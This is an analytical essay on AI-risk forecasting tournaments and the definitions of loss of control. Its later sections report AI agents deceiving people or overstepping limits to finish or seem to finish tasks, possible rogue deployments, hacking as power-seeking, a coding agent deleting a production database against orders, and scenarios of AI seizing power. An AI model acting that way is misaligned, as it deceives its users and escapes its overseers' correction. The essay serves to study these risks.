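# Can loss of control over AI be forecast? Superforecasters and domain experts compared

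## The 2022 tournament and the gap it found

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting competition about threats to humanity's survival, including nuclear war, pandemics and artificial intelligence. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which the psychologist Philip Tetlock co-founded, ran it from June to October 2022. It brought together domain experts, who work on a particular threat, and superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts on shorter-term, more ordinary questions. The experts' median estimates of the risk from AI were several times higher than the superforecasters', and four months of discussion barely changed either group's estimates.

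One fear behind the AI estimates is loss of control, when people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems. Researchers disagree about exactly where it begins. The tournament asked about deaths rather than loss of control.

### Forecasts and forecasters

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, such as a 5% chance that it happens by 2050. A single outcome can hardly show such a forecast to be wrong, since things with a 5% chance do sometimes happen. Checking accuracy takes many forecasts. If someone gives a 20% chance to each of a hundred separate events, about twenty of them should occur.

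Forecasting also requires events that an observer can recognise, so tournaments attach resolution criteria to each question, which are written rules for deciding whether the event has happened. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), FRI's research director said the organisers had found that definitions of the danger in earlier writing on AI risk ranged from people being annoyed by AI to AI killing everyone. Two writers' percentages might therefore refer to entirely different events. FRI spent about six months on its definitions, and Karger said the one for an AI-caused catastrophe alone ran to three pages.

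The superforecasters came from Tetlock's earlier research. Over a year or two, they had given very accurate answers to questions such as who would win a foreign election, what gold would cost or whether a country would see protests. That record is good evidence of skill at such questions, but much weaker evidence of skill at forecasting the year 2100. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, says that little is known about whether superforecasters' accuracy carries over to technical subjects, long horizons or unprecedented events.

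The domain experts had published on nuclear weapons, biological threats or AI, or worked on them in industry. Two analysts sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third settled their disagreements. In the XPT's results, "expert" can mean all of these people or only specialists in the risk being forecast, which affects how to interpret the numbers.

### How the tournament worked

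In the summer of 2021, Tetlock and Karger applied for money to run the tournament. The philosopher Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, which included a table of his risk estimates. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century at 10%. Many people quoted the table, but it was one person's opinion, and Karger and Tetlock could find no systematic survey of what a larger group believed.

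*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argued that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good near-term proxies for distant outcomes are hard to find. The XPT was an attempt to get around these problems with a different design.

The tournament had 169 participants: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, about 30 of whom specialized in AI. (Some of FRI's posts swap the first two numbers, but 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so there must have been more than 80.) Each participant forecast the main risks by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions on topics such as the cost of the largest AI training run.

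The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then revised them in teams made up either of superforecasters or of experts from all the fields. In the third stage, FRI merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. In the fourth, each team saw other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Participants wrote down their reasons at every stage, and the record came to more than five million words.

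FRI paid participants for accurate forecasts and awarded prizes for persuasive written arguments. Outcomes after 2030 would come too late to determine payments, so for those dates it used reciprocal scoring, which paid participants more the better they predicted the forecasts of other experts and superforecasters.

### What the AI questions asked

Participants estimated the probability of two outcomes by 2030, 2050 and 2100. In the catastrophe question, AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. In the extinction question, AI would "cause human extinction" or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive.

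The word "cause" is hard to interpret in both. The teams' written arguments, which Hadshar quotes at length, show that participants read it broadly. Some had in mind an AI system that prevents humans from shutting it down. Others counted a pathogen that an AI releases by accident, or a nuclear war that begins because armed forces relied on AI they did not understand. One team wrote of AI used in already dangerous fields, such as war and pathogens. A forecaster could therefore give a high probability without expecting any AI to act against its makers.

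Several teams also gave the figure of 5,000 survivors as a reason for low estimates. One pointed to the two million people living in the Sahara and to roughly ten thousand in uncontacted tribes. Others argued that an AI would have no reason to hunt down people in remote places. These arguments are about how hard it is to kill nearly everyone, and a person could accept them and still expect AI to do enormous harm. The catastrophe forecasts mostly avoid this problem, so they are the better guide to how dangerous each group thought AI was.

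### The numbers

The table gives each group's median forecast. The AI figures come from Hadshar, and the all-cause figures come from *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the 2023 post in which the Forecasting Research Institute released its full report.

| Outcome | By | Superforecasters | Experts | Which experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 30 AI experts |
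| AI catastrophe | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 30 AI experts |
| AI catastrophe | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 30 AI experts |
| AI extinction | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 29 AI experts |
| AI extinction | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 29 AI experts |
| AI extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 29 AI experts |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 2100 | 9% | 20% | All fields |
| Extinction from any cause | 2100 | 1% | 6% | All fields |

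The AI experts gave a probability of catastrophe by 2100 between five and six times as high as the superforecasters did, and a probability of extinction about eight times as high. For 2030 the ratios are far larger, 35 for catastrophe and 200 for extinction, but both groups' probabilities are very small.

FRI reports that AI divided the groups more than any other risk. This is true in percentage points, since they are almost ten points apart on AI catastrophe by 2100, but AI stands out less when the forecasts are compared as ratios. Nuclear experts put extinction through nuclear war by 2100 at about 0.5% and superforecasters at 0.07%, a factor of seven, which is close to the factor for AI. On natural dangers such as asteroids, the two groups agreed almost exactly, at about 0.004%. Karger sensibly infers that experts don't simply inflate every small probability, or they would have inflated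 this one too. The geological record supplies a starting rate for natural dangers, which both groups found, but there is no such record for AI.

Superforecasters rated AI the most likely cause of human extinction by 2100 among the risks they considered, though they thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe. Although the two groups disagreed widely about the probabilities, both gave AI the largest share when FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks.

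The two groups disagreed much more about the consequences of advanced AI than about when it would arrive. The AI experts' median date for an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of capabilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. The experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

A survey after the tournament gives a rough check on how much the timing matters. Respondents estimated the risk of extinction by 2100, assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can cheaply replace all human labour, arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% without that assumption to 1% with it, and the AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and six times with it, so doubts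 about whether AGI will come soon account for some of the gap, but not most of it. The survey defined extinction less carefully than the tournament had, and only 20-odd AI experts answered, so the exact ratios deserve little weight.

Nobody can score the forecasts for 2100 yet. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

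### Few changed their minds

The tournament offered money for good arguments, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the study, that neither side materially changed the other's views. This was true even among the most active participants. A commenter under Hadshar's post quotes the blogger Scott Alexander as saying that FRI went back to a few forecasters in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and that most of them kept their numbers.

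People who rated the risk from AI high also tended to rate biological and nuclear risks high, yet learning more about neural networks would give someone no obvious reason to worry more about nuclear weapons. The correlation suggests that participants disagreed partly because they differed in how fragile they think the world is, or in how they generally handle small probabilities, and arguments about AI would not address either difference.

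### Complaints about recruitment and effort

Some participants criticised the tournament. In comments under Hadshar's post, one said they had been counted as a superforecaster without being one, and that only about a third of their team joined the discussion. Another remembered forecasters who gave an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible because the later deadline includes the earlier one, and one who expected fewer than 100 humans ever to be born in the future. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, thought the organisers should have focused the debate on a few central disagreements instead of spreading it over 59 questions, and said that further discussion yielded little after a couple of weeks. A participant who commented on FRI's announcement recalled that feedback usually took more than a week to arrive and that teammates were mostly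 anonymous usernames.

These are a few people's recollections, and at least one other participant found the discussions in the later stages the best. A few absurd answers also have little effect on a median, so careless work by a minority could not have produced a gap this large, though it may well have made persuasion harder.

Recruitment is the more serious problem. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI catastrophe is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out before the end, which left about 39 experts and 72 superforecasters. FRI concedes in its report that the experts who signed up cannot represent their fields as a whole. The experts' 3% and 12% are therefore the forecasts of some 30 AI specialists who were willing to spend months on a tournament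 about existential risk. AI researchers in general might have given lower figures.

The forecasts may also have depended on how FRI asked for them. The background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5% by one commenter's count. Seeing such a list can shift people's answers towards its figures, but superforecasters saw the same list and ended far below it, so it could explain the gap only if experts were much more suggestible. A separate test on the general public is more concerning. When FRI asked for odds instead of percentages and gave examples of very rare events, the median estimate of extinction risk fell by about six orders of magnitude. An FRI employee, speaking personally, thought the effect would be weaker among tournament participants, since most of the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible,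 but FRI did not test it in the tournament.

The Unjournal, which publishes open reviews of research, released two reviews of the study in the summer of 2024, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024). It later had the AI model Claude compare the reviewers' points with the journal version. The resulting *Deep Analysis* lists issues the reviewers raised, including the choice of experts, the lack of training for participants, the display of earlier forecasts and the effect of dropouts. It finds no formal analysis of dropouts in the published paper. The Unjournal warned that Claude's comparison might contain errors, so the list is at best a guide to what the reviews discuss.

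Karger answers the complaint about effort by pointing to a later FRI study, in which people on both sides of the AI question spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on it. They largely came to understand each other's arguments but converged very little, and Karger sees no evidence that 1,000 hours would have brought them closer. This is a good reply to the claim that lazy participants caused the stalemate, but it doesn't address the complaint about recruitment, because a longer argument among the same sort of people cannot show what a more representative group of AI experts would have said.

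## Why months of argument did not bring the groups together

In the later study that Karger cites, FRI recruited 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI and had them argue for eight weeks in April and May 2023 to find the source of their disagreement together, a method called adversarial collaboration. The two sides finished about 20 percentage points apart. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024, with a journal version in 2025), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues weigh four explanations: that the groups had not engaged properly with each other, that they expected different things in the next few years, that they expected different things in the more distant future, or that they differed about much more than AI.

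### The 2023 study

The 11 "skeptics" had all taken part in the XPT, where they put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and gave careful reasons. Nine were superforecasters and two domain experts. FRI wanted the 11 "concerned" participants to be people likely to put that chance above 10%. It began with names from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Because FRI chose people for their disagreement, the gap between these groups does not measure how far apart superforecasters and experts are in general.

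Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They had to summarise each other's views and then look for questions that might change their minds. The skeptics also read essays on AI risk and questioned specialists in three seminars. The skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned group spent 31, so Karger's figure of 50 to 100 hours fits the skeptics much better.

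Participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

Little of this small movement came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them, excluding one who corrected a typing error. The gap also did not depend on how hard it is to kill the last survivors. When FRI asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median was 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the skeptics.

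### How well they understood each other

After the XPT, some readers suspected that the superforecasters had not fully understood the case for AI risk. FRI tested this by asking everyone at the end of the discussions for the three best arguments on each side. The skeptics and the concerned group each summarized the other's case in a way that largely matched what the other group wrote. Most participants were also satisfied with the people they had argued against.

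The skeptics' summary of the concerned group's arguments did not fully match that group's own list. It left out the first claim on the list, that humanity will survive only if many things go right, which is close to the centre of the dispute. A commenter noticed the omission under the summary that the Forecasting Research Institute posted. Some participants also complained that the other side had misunderstood them. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against poor engagement as an explanation for the disagreement "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another. "Moderate" seems right, since people can summarise an argument well without taking it seriously.

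Scholars who try adversarial collaboration often fail to converge. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed people who had taken part in such projects. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated. Some of those scholars had run new studies together, whereas FRI's participants mostly had each other's comments and some reading, which gave them little new evidence about what AI will do.

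### How to measure a crux

Perhaps the groups simply expected different things to happen by 2030. If so, there should be cruxes, nearer questions whose answers would change someone's forecast of the distant outcome. FRI and the participants thought of about 250 and turned the most promising into forecasting questions. For each one, participants estimated the chance of the event, C, and the chance of existential catastrophe, U, if C happened. FRI then worked out what they must believe if C did not happen, because the two possibilities have to average out to the original forecast:

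P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + P(not C) × P(U|not C)

In an invented example, a concerned forecaster whose forecast is 20% gives a crux a 30% chance of happening and would raise the forecast to 35% if it did. That possibility contributes 10.5 of the 20 percentage points. The other 9.5 must come from the 70% chance that the event does not happen, so the forecast would have to fall to 13.6% in that case. A skeptic whose forecast is 0.12% gives the same crux a 10% chance and would move to 0.6% if it happened and 0.07% if it did not.

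The concerned forecaster and the skeptic are now 19.88 points apart. They would be 34.4 points apart if the crux event happened and 13.5 if it did not. Weighting these gaps by the concerned forecaster's 30% probability of the event gives an expected gap of 19.77 points, so the crux would hardly narrow the gap. At that weighting, only the skeptic is expected to move, because the concerned forecaster's two possible forecasts average exactly 20%. Using the skeptic's 10% instead gives an expected gap of 15.6 points. If both had given the crux the same probability, the expected gap in points would not have changed, so a crux can narrow this gap in expectation only when people disagree about how likely it is.

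FRI's own measures use logarithms instead of subtraction. Value of information (VOI) is how far one person should expect to move on learning the answer:

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U|not C), P(U))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another:

KL(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

With base-10 logarithms, the invented crux is worth 0.012 to the concerned forecaster and 0.0003 to the skeptic. Someone who is already almost sure has little left to learn, so FRI also divides each figure by the maximum that person could gain, from finding out for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. The crux is worth about 6% of that maximum to the concerned forecaster and 7% to the skeptic.

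Value of discrimination (VOD) is how much closer two people should expect to be once they know the answer. If their forecasts are a and b, FRI takes the distance between them as D = KL(a, b) + KL(b, a), and calculates:

VOD = D now − [p × D if C happens + (1 − p) × D if it does not]

A positive result means the two should expect to agree more. Here p combines their estimates of the crux's probability by taking the geometric mean of their odds. For the invented pair, p is 18% and the crux removes about 17% of their disagreement, compared with about 0.5% in the first calculation. Much of that difference comes from the choice of whose probability to use, so FRI's percentages depend heavily on a technical choice with no obviously correct answer.

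### Which questions mattered

None of FRI's real questions was as useful a crux for the typical pair as the invented one. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside a controlled setting. Counting both a quick and a longer version of the question, it was the most useful crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant.

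Learning whether evaluators find these abilities would remove, on average, 5.35% of the disagreement for the median pair on this question. Rosenberg and colleagues describe this as a fall from 22.7 points to 21.48, but that applies a percentage from the logarithmic measure to a gap in points. A weighted average of the two possible gaps is about 21.7. Both estimates show a small effect, which comes from the case where evaluators find nothing and the concerned participant lowers their forecast. If evaluators did find these abilities, the pair would be about 30 points apart, because the concerned participant would raise their forecast much more than the skeptic would.

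The table gives each group's median chance that an event happens by 2030, and its value of information as a share of the maximum.

| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Chance, skeptics | Value, concerned | Value, skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 2.43% | 0% |
| Major powers declare war and fight for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 2.04% | 0% |
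| Evaluators find the autonomous abilities described above | 25% | 1% | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median XPT superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Top superforecasters think technology able to cause extinction is very likely by 2100 | 40% | 20% | 0% | 0.45% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 0.29% | 0% |

Each group would learn most from seeing people like its own members change their minds. FRI doubts that this is simple deference. If people whose reasoning you trust have changed their minds by 2030, something has probably happened that would change yours too. But the skeptics placed no value on learning that alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, had changed their views, so good news from that field would reassure only the other group. Several popular topics, including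 faster US economic growth and compulsory testing of AI systems, had no informational value for the median member of either group. Both groups indicated that their forecasts of catastrophe would barely change if AI solved the Collatz conjecture or one of the Hilbert or Millennium Prize problems then unsolved. A large surprise about what AI can do may therefore hardly change the argument about its danger.

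These forecasts are fragile. FRI twice asked the concerned group how likely existential catastrophe would be if AI caused two disasters, the second larger than the first. Their median forecast was 37% after about ten minutes' thought and 17% after about an hour. FRI never asked how people would react to several surprises together, so the small percentages for single cruxes cannot simply be added up. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently give more than a 10% chance of ever raising that forecast to 1%, which limits how informative any question can be to a skeptic.

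The participants may also have chosen poor questions. To find better ones, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They asked what events would change each person's estimate of the risk of extinction from AI, and wrote 75 questions from the answers. Eight superforecasters then rated the questions. When 13 of them were compared with ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites, nine did better than all ten.

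The most informative question, scoring 6.3% of the maximum, was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffective. The next, at 3.6%, was whether AI systems would deprive many people of basic freedoms by 2030, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. The best website question scored 0.28%, though those questions weren't written as warning signs. Experts also highly valued the question of whether anyone would have built an aligned AGI by 2070, while superforecasters placed more value on questions about concrete harm. The scores are rough because there were so few raters, but the groups differed in much the same way as in the adversarial collaboration.

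### The 2030 questions so far

The question about autonomous abilities is still open, but AI has come closer to meeting its criteria. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents inside the leading companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge or permission. They could not keep one going against a determined effort to shut it down, so they fall short of FRI's question, which requires an ability to avoid deactivation. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. The skeptics' median of 1% by the end of 2030 now looks too low.

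Another question was whether developers would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it sought power, with hacking counted as power-seeking. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) discusses an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, as well as wider patterns across the industry. Such incidents make the power-seeking condition easier to meet. It is less clear what counts as disabling or destroying a system, since stopping one misbehaving agent is different from retiring the model behind it. Alarming behaviour also does not imply that a catastrophe is close. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which deals with AI that automates AI research, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed an early-warning threshold but judged the catastrophic risk from them to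 be low.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups' forecasts were much closer when FRI asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. Participants forecast the chance that AI would cause extinction, cut the human population by more than half, or leave people with well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale.

| Period | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
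| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(The skeptics' figures for the separate periods add up to more than 30% because medians need not sum.)

On this evidence, many skeptics expect serious trouble from AI and disagree with the concerned group mainly about when. But FRI changed both the period and the outcome. With the deadline kept at 2100, the wider list of harms cuts the ratio between the groups' forecasts from about 170 to under 5, yet increases the gap from 20 to 27 percentage points. The groups come within ten points only over the longer period. Similar totals of 30% or 40% also hide disagreement about individual harms. The concerned group's median forecast for AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100 was 12%, and the skeptics' was 0.02%.

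Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, with medians of 88% and 90%, so expectations of slower AI research explain little of the disagreement. The skeptics expected a long delay between that point and AI running the world, and the groups' median dates for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future were about four centuries apart. The skeptics thought important tasks would still need people, robots would lag behind software, and companies or governments might choose not to deploy the most powerful systems.

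The groups also disagreed about which goals an advanced AI would pursue. Concerned participants relied on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will pursue the same intermediate ones, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. Skeptics accepted that this could happen but saw no reason to think it likely. They pointed out that deception and violence have downsides for the agent using them, and that AI trained on human data might pick up human values. Evidence from 2026 supports parts of both positions. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work, or to appear to have finished it. But outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent taking extreme steps to gain long-term power.

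Even if the groups had agreed about economic growth, they might still have disagreed about the risk from AI. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, and the skeptics gave 2%. But ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took it as a sign of dangerously capable AI, and others as proof that people had managed to control AI.

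### Long arguments and base rates

Rosenberg and colleagues' last explanation is that the groups differ about what counts as good evidence. Skeptics distrusted long chains of reasoning, and three of them named this as their main disagreement with the other side. For AI to cause extinction, somebody must build a system far more capable than people, its goals must conflict with human survival, and it must then escape control and overcome every attempt to stop it. If there were five such steps, each with an even chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all five would be about 3%.

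The concerned group uses the same arithmetic in reverse. One of its members, whom FRI calls Teshi, explained that the group multiplies the chances of everything that has to go right, such as solving alignment and getting rival developers to cooperate, and treats extinction as what happens otherwise. Multiplication cannot show which outcome is the default, because that depends on whether highly capable AI is dangerous unless people do something special to make it safe. This is what the two groups were arguing about in the first place.

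Skeptics also argued from base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before. Humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, new technology usually spreads slowly, and many confident predictions of technological disaster have failed. The concerned group replied that base rates are a poor guide to an unprecedented event. This is a strong reply to the point about survival, since humans have never lived alongside machines that could outthink them, but a weaker one to the record of failed predictions, because those also concerned technologies that seemed new at the time.

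The concerned group also used base rates. They pointed to the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. One participant lowered their estimate from 22.9% to 17.5% after finding that the record of human species driving one another extinct was less bleak than they had thought. Both sides drew on history, but it was harder to decide which part of it resembles the arrival of advanced AI.

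Readers continued the argument in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary. One suggested that the concerned side has to rely on theory, because anyone who predicts a break with the past must explain why it will happen, while a skeptic can point out that nothing like it ever has. Another agreed but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is a good reason for making them. This commenter added that an argument that fails to persuade smart people with good forecasting records is probably not strong enough to outweigh that history of error.

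The second commenter is right that a case is no more likely to be true because it is harder to make. But the superforecasters' resistance is strong evidence only if they are good at judging this kind of argument, and they earned their track records on different kinds of questions. The general rule about long arguments is a good reason to move down from 20%, but it doesn't specify how far, so it cannot by itself justify going as low as 0.12%.

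Asking for a single probability may be part of the problem. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance and much less from chance. Its example is a die that has a star on one side and may have stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six but could be as high as four in six. A skeptic who counts only demonstrated dangers and a concerned forecaster who counts everything still possible could give very different numbers from the same knowledge. This could explain only part of the gap, because the groups also disagreed about definite events, such as what evaluators would find by 2030.

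It is also unclear whether the concerned participants trust long arguments in general or only this one. A commenter suspected they might be making an unjustified exception for an idea they were attached to. FRI did not test them on other subjects, but it proposed doing so and checking whether people who trust such arguments make more accurate forecasts.

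## Whether the questions measured loss of control

Nearly all of these forecasts were about AI killing people or destroying civilisation. Losing control of AI is a different event, and either can happen without the other. If AI systems came to run every large company, government and army, and nobody could overrule them, people would have lost control even if the systems harmed nobody and the economy kept growing. And if a government told its AI systems to design and release a pathogen, and they did exactly as it wished, a billion people could die without the government ever losing control of the systems.

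A third case is slower and harder to classify. In a paper quoted in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence without AI systems coordinating to seize it. As machines become more competitive than people at work, decision-making and even art, companies and governments need people less and so have less reason to do what people want, even if each AI system obeys its owner throughout.

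### What a death count leaves out

The XPT's catastrophe question, in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, would include the pathogen if the judges accepted AI as its cause, but not the peaceful takeover. In the 2023 study, FRI asked about a much more severe outcome, existential catastrophe, which it defined as either extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". In such a collapse, annual world output stays below $1 trillion in 2022 dollars, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. World output in 2022 was about $100 trillion, so almost the whole economy would have to disappear. This definition excludes the pathogen as well, since the seven billion survivors would presumably rebuild. Rosenberg and colleagues report that skeptics gave some weight to a future like this, in which AI causes a major collapse and humanity recovers.

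In the comments on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, FRI's summary of the study, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that the definition covered only about a quarter, he estimated, of the existential catastrophe he expected from AI takeover. He expected that, by default, the economy would grow enormously after a takeover and whoever held power would keep some humans alive. In one of his scenarios, AIs kill hundreds of millions or billions of people while seizing power, but the population never falls below a million. In another, AIs gain control of an AI company, form a partnership with a powerful country and build up influence until killing people would bring them no advantage. In a third, they win legal rights and earn most of the world's wealth peacefully. Greenblatt accepted that people might disagree about how bad the last two would be, since everyone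 alive at the time could live a full life in reasonable comfort. He counted them as existential catastrophes because humanity would have lost its say over the long-run future.

FRI replied that it had first wanted a definition closer to Toby Ord's, which includes permanent dystopias and the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. After a few interviews with experts, it found no satisfactory resolution criteria for those parts, and its advisers from the concerned side thought extinction and collapse would cover enough of the risk. FRI also pointed to its question about AI killing more than 60% of humanity, on which the groups still disagreed widely. But that question is also defined by deaths, so it does not measure their views on takeovers in which few people die.

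Some participants did have such takeovers in mind. One of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to "takeover", and so had hardly become more optimistic. An anonymous skeptic wrote of vastly superintelligent AI that "of course it will take power", and expected it to have absorbed human values from its training. This skeptic may have given a low forecast more because they expected AI to rule kindly than because they expected people to stay in charge.

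### Misuse and AI acting alone

A survey within the 2023 study separated several outcomes that the main question had combined. The table gives each group's median forecast.

| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| AI causes extinction intentionally | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% |
| Misuse of AI causes a large drop in well-being | 2% | 4% |

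The concerned group's estimate for extinction through misuse was about 17 times the skeptics', but its estimate for AI intentionally causing extinction was 600 times theirs. The skeptics gave the higher estimate for misuse that badly damages well-being. The groups therefore disagreed most about AI acting against everyone's wishes, which is much closer to a disagreement about control than the main question could show. Each group had only 11 people, so the exact ratios mean little, but the difference between 17 and 600 is too large to dismiss easily.

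### Asking about power directly

FRI tried to ask about takeover by having participants give the year, if any, by which they expected to agree that AI had "displaced humans as the primary force that determines what happens in the future". To count, AI would also have to dominate humans at least as much as humans dominated other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the skeptics, three of whom answered "never".

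This question includes the peaceful takeover and gradual disempowerment but excludes the pathogen. It also includes futures that few people would call a loss of control. FRI conceded that humans might choose to defer to AI advisers. It also conceded that the question was ambiguous if humans and AI merged, which some skeptics thought could happen. Some participants did not regard displacement as a bad outcome.

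The dates show how much the main question left out. The median concerned participant thought displacement more likely than not by 2045, while the group's median for existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%. A person who held both views would see at least a 30% chance that AI is in charge by 2045 but no existential catastrophe, as FRI defined it, happens by 2100.

Official definitions are no more consistent. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research compared several. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report's definition applies only when AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal covers any system that behaves contrary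 to its instructions. An AI coding system has already wiped a production database after its user told it to change nothing. That incident would meet the bill's definition and arguably the EU's. A forecaster could therefore put the chance of loss of control by 2030 at 100% under one definition and close to zero under another.

To bring some order to this, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, 12 of them concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They then proposed three degrees:

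- Deviation causes less than about $1.4 billion of damage, a threshold they adapted from a US homeland security assessment, and is easy to contain. They do not count it as loss of control.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity. The other four scenarios, all of them human extinction, belong here.

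Excluding minor failures is sensible, but economic damage is a poor measure of loss of control. A peaceful takeover in a growing economy might cause no economic damage, though it would meet the International AI Safety Report's definition. Stix and colleagues wanted to measure both how severe an event is and how hard it is to stop, but they used the same dollar estimate for both. The second bears much more directly on control, so it needed its own measure. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that damage may be an imperfect proxy, and they left human disempowerment out of their study because it is so uncertain.

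The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a dashboard on which leading AI models forecast risks every week. One question covers "AI-enabled human disempowerment". This comes closer to loss of control because it doesn't require any deaths, but "AI-enabled" could also describe a dictator who uses obedient AI to take power. Another set of questions covers the total harm from misalignment incidents, in which AI systems act against people's intentions. Each threshold can be reached through deaths, illness or economic damage, for example 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in economic damage. These questions separate AI's own misbehaviour from misuse, but a takeover that harmed nobody would add nothing to the total.

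The next table applies the definitions to the three cases.

| Definition | Peaceful AI takeover | Pathogen from obedient AI | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies | No | Yes | No |
| Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | No | No | No |
| AI displaces humans as the main force | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU code of practice | Yes | No | Unclear |
| International AI Safety Report | Yes | No | Unclear |
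| Bounded or Strict loss of control | Unclear | No | Out of scope |
| AIRO: human disempowerment | Probably | Probably not | Probably |
| AIRO: misalignment incidents | Probably not | No | Probably not |

The two official definitions leave it unclear whether gradual disempowerment counts as loss of control, because people might still be able to switch off any particular model even if they could no longer manage without AI as a whole.

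### How the forecasts change with the event

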